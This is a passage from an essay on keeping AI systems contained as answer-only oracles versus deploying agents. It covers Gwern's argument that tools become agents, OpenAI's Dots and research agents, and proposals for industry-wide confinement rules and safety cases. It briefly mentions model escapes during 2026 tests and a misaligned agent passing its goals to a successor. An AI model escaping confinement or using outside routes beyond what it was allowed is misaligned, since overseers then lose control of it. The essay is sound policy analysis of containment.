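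The laboratory's drug is in a field where answers are less scarce. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may overrepresent frequent AI users.

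If scientists already have more ideas than they can test, they lose less by limiting how many answers they take from an oracle. But an oracle that only supplies ideas faster doesn't shorten testing, the slowest part of the work. If finding a molecule takes one year and testing it takes nine, an oracle that finds one instantly shortens the project only from ten years to nine. An oracle would help much more by choosing better molecules, and naming these takes no more bits than naming worse ones. If one candidate in ten normally survives testing, but half of the oracle's choices do, the laboratory needs an average of two sets of trials instead of ten.

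An agent would face the same bottleneck unless it could do the experiments. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a candidate in mathematics at almost no cost, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. So for now, an agent has less of an advantage over an oracle in drug testing than in work done entirely on computers.

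People also spend time checking the output of AI that isn't contained. Among the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Requiring two people to review every answer would take more time, but scientists who use AI carefully already do part of this checking.

### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known argument that developers will not limit AI to answering questions. Gwern uses "tool AI" for a system that provides information and leaves people to act on it, as a map program does, and "agent AI" for one that acts on its own. He argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and more intelligent.

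One argument against relying on restricted answers is that people want results, and the person who carries out the advice is often the slowest part of the process. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. The supervisor may also stop improving the decisions. When people and chess programs first played as teams, the people chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, the people's mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

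Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at thinking. An agent can decide which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which programs to use. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can reach a conclusion with fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. An agent can also choose to just answer, so in principle it should match a tool at any task, provided it learns when acting doesn't help.

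This last step compares performance but leaves out harm. A misaligned system is dangerous because it can act, so giving it more options does not help its owners. Many of the useful actions on Gwern's list also need no access to the outside world. A system in a sealed building can still decide how long to think, or write and run a program, and the models in the physics test did almost as well when they could act only inside a sandbox. His second argument is therefore much stronger against a system with no freedom at all than against a confined agent that sends out one number.

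Perhaps most of a system's intelligence comes from learning to predict a large, fixed dataset, with comparatively little training in how to act. In that case, tools and agents could specialise in different work, and the best tools might be nearly as capable as the best agents. But the argument about usefulness would still hold, because people would rather pay for a system that books a flight than one that only recommends it.

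The pressure can also come from the AI's answers. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of the resources its owner controls, and perhaps the most effective one. If the staff ask for the best way to run a drug trial, the best answer may be to let the oracle run it. They can forbid such plans, but then they have to accept a worse one. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their users want them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, even if its developers would prefer a docile tool.

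### What developers sell and what they use

Products in 2026 mostly support Gwern's prediction. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents its Dots as assistants that take on continuing responsibilities, such as noticing a rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that they can sign in to websites with a password manager. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that they will soon have their own email addresses. An assistant with a user's passwords and its own email address has many of the routes to the outside world that a container is meant to close.

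OpenAI still requires users to approve each purchase, which is some evidence against the idea that competition removes every human check. The limited release of Dots is weaker evidence of restraint. At first, only subscribers paying at least $100 a month could use Dots on personal accounts, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz this was because Dots need a lot of computing power and the company wanted to learn how people used them.

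Companies that build agents may be the most tempted to use them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that the company published in November. Without help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of computing a day, which suggests how much the company values work that an oracle could not do directly.

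A contained system could write the same code and leave a person to run it. But if a researcher's agents prepared 20 experiments a day and each took half an hour to review properly, the reviews would take ten hours and leave no time for anything else. Containment is therefore most burdensome in the work that produces the next generation of AI. Mistakes are also especially serious there, because a misaligned agent that helps to train its successor may pass on its goals.

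A contained system could still have customers. A pharmaceutical company that needs one good molecule can wait a week for a ten-bit answer, and a mathematician can wait for a proof. Gwern's argument is strongest for work that involves many small decisions, such as managing someone's email or a computer network, where waiting for a person removes most of the value.

### Developers who hold back

Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, though he expects the pressure to remain. Developers do sometimes slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

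According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models after the break-in, and accepted that isolated environments alone could not contain them. Pausing during a race sets a developer back, so this is better evidence of restraint than a statement of concern would be.

The restraint was temporary, though. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company keeps models in sandboxes during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely while its own staff use them, and finally releases them with protections against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the August statement. By October, Chandra and colleagues were running the model on physics problems with ordinary consumer software.

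OpenAI has thus shown that it will accept a delay and a period of confinement. The laboratory's plan would require more, because its oracle would never leave the box, even after passing every test. OpenAI does leave open a longer-lasting limit on rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It says that whether to pursue this must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. But it has not promised to keep any particular system contained.

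### When only one developer contains its system

A laboratory that accepts every limit still confines only its own oracle, so a moderately effective rule that all developers follow can reduce the overall risk more than one perfect container. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If one developer builds a perfect container and the others change nothing, the chance falls to about 19%. If all five halve their risk instead, it falls to about 12%.

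If one developer limits its AI alone, the restraint could backfire. Its customers might move to a competitor whose agents do more, and news of what its oracle had achieved might attract money to less careful projects. A shared rule reduces the risk of losing customers by placing similar limits on every developer.

OpenAI has suggested the beginnings of such a rule. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning (training with rewards). Ideally, each document would amount to a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in other industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and its guidelines do not bind other companies.

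To cover confinement, the document could list every route out of the environment where a model trains or takes tests, and state who or what receives information through each one. Outside testers could then try those routes and look for others. The rule would have to apply before release, because the escapes of 2026 happened during tests. It should also require developers to tell one another about escapes quickly, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for escapes by its own models.

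Inspectors could enforce such a rule more easily than one about goals, but they could still miss a copy of the model running in another building. To rule that out, they would need to know where developers keep large numbers of AI chips and what they use them for. The parties would also have to agree on when a model becomes dangerous enough for the rule to apply. OpenAI wrote its own cybersecurity threshold, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to judge that its model falls just below the threshold.

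Published models are even harder to cover, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a container. In the physics test, with web access, the downloadable models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21 of the 50 problems, well behind Astra. An agreement to confine only the leading companies' systems would stop being enough once downloadable models became as dangerous as those systems. To remain effective after that, it would also have to restrict which weights developers may publish.
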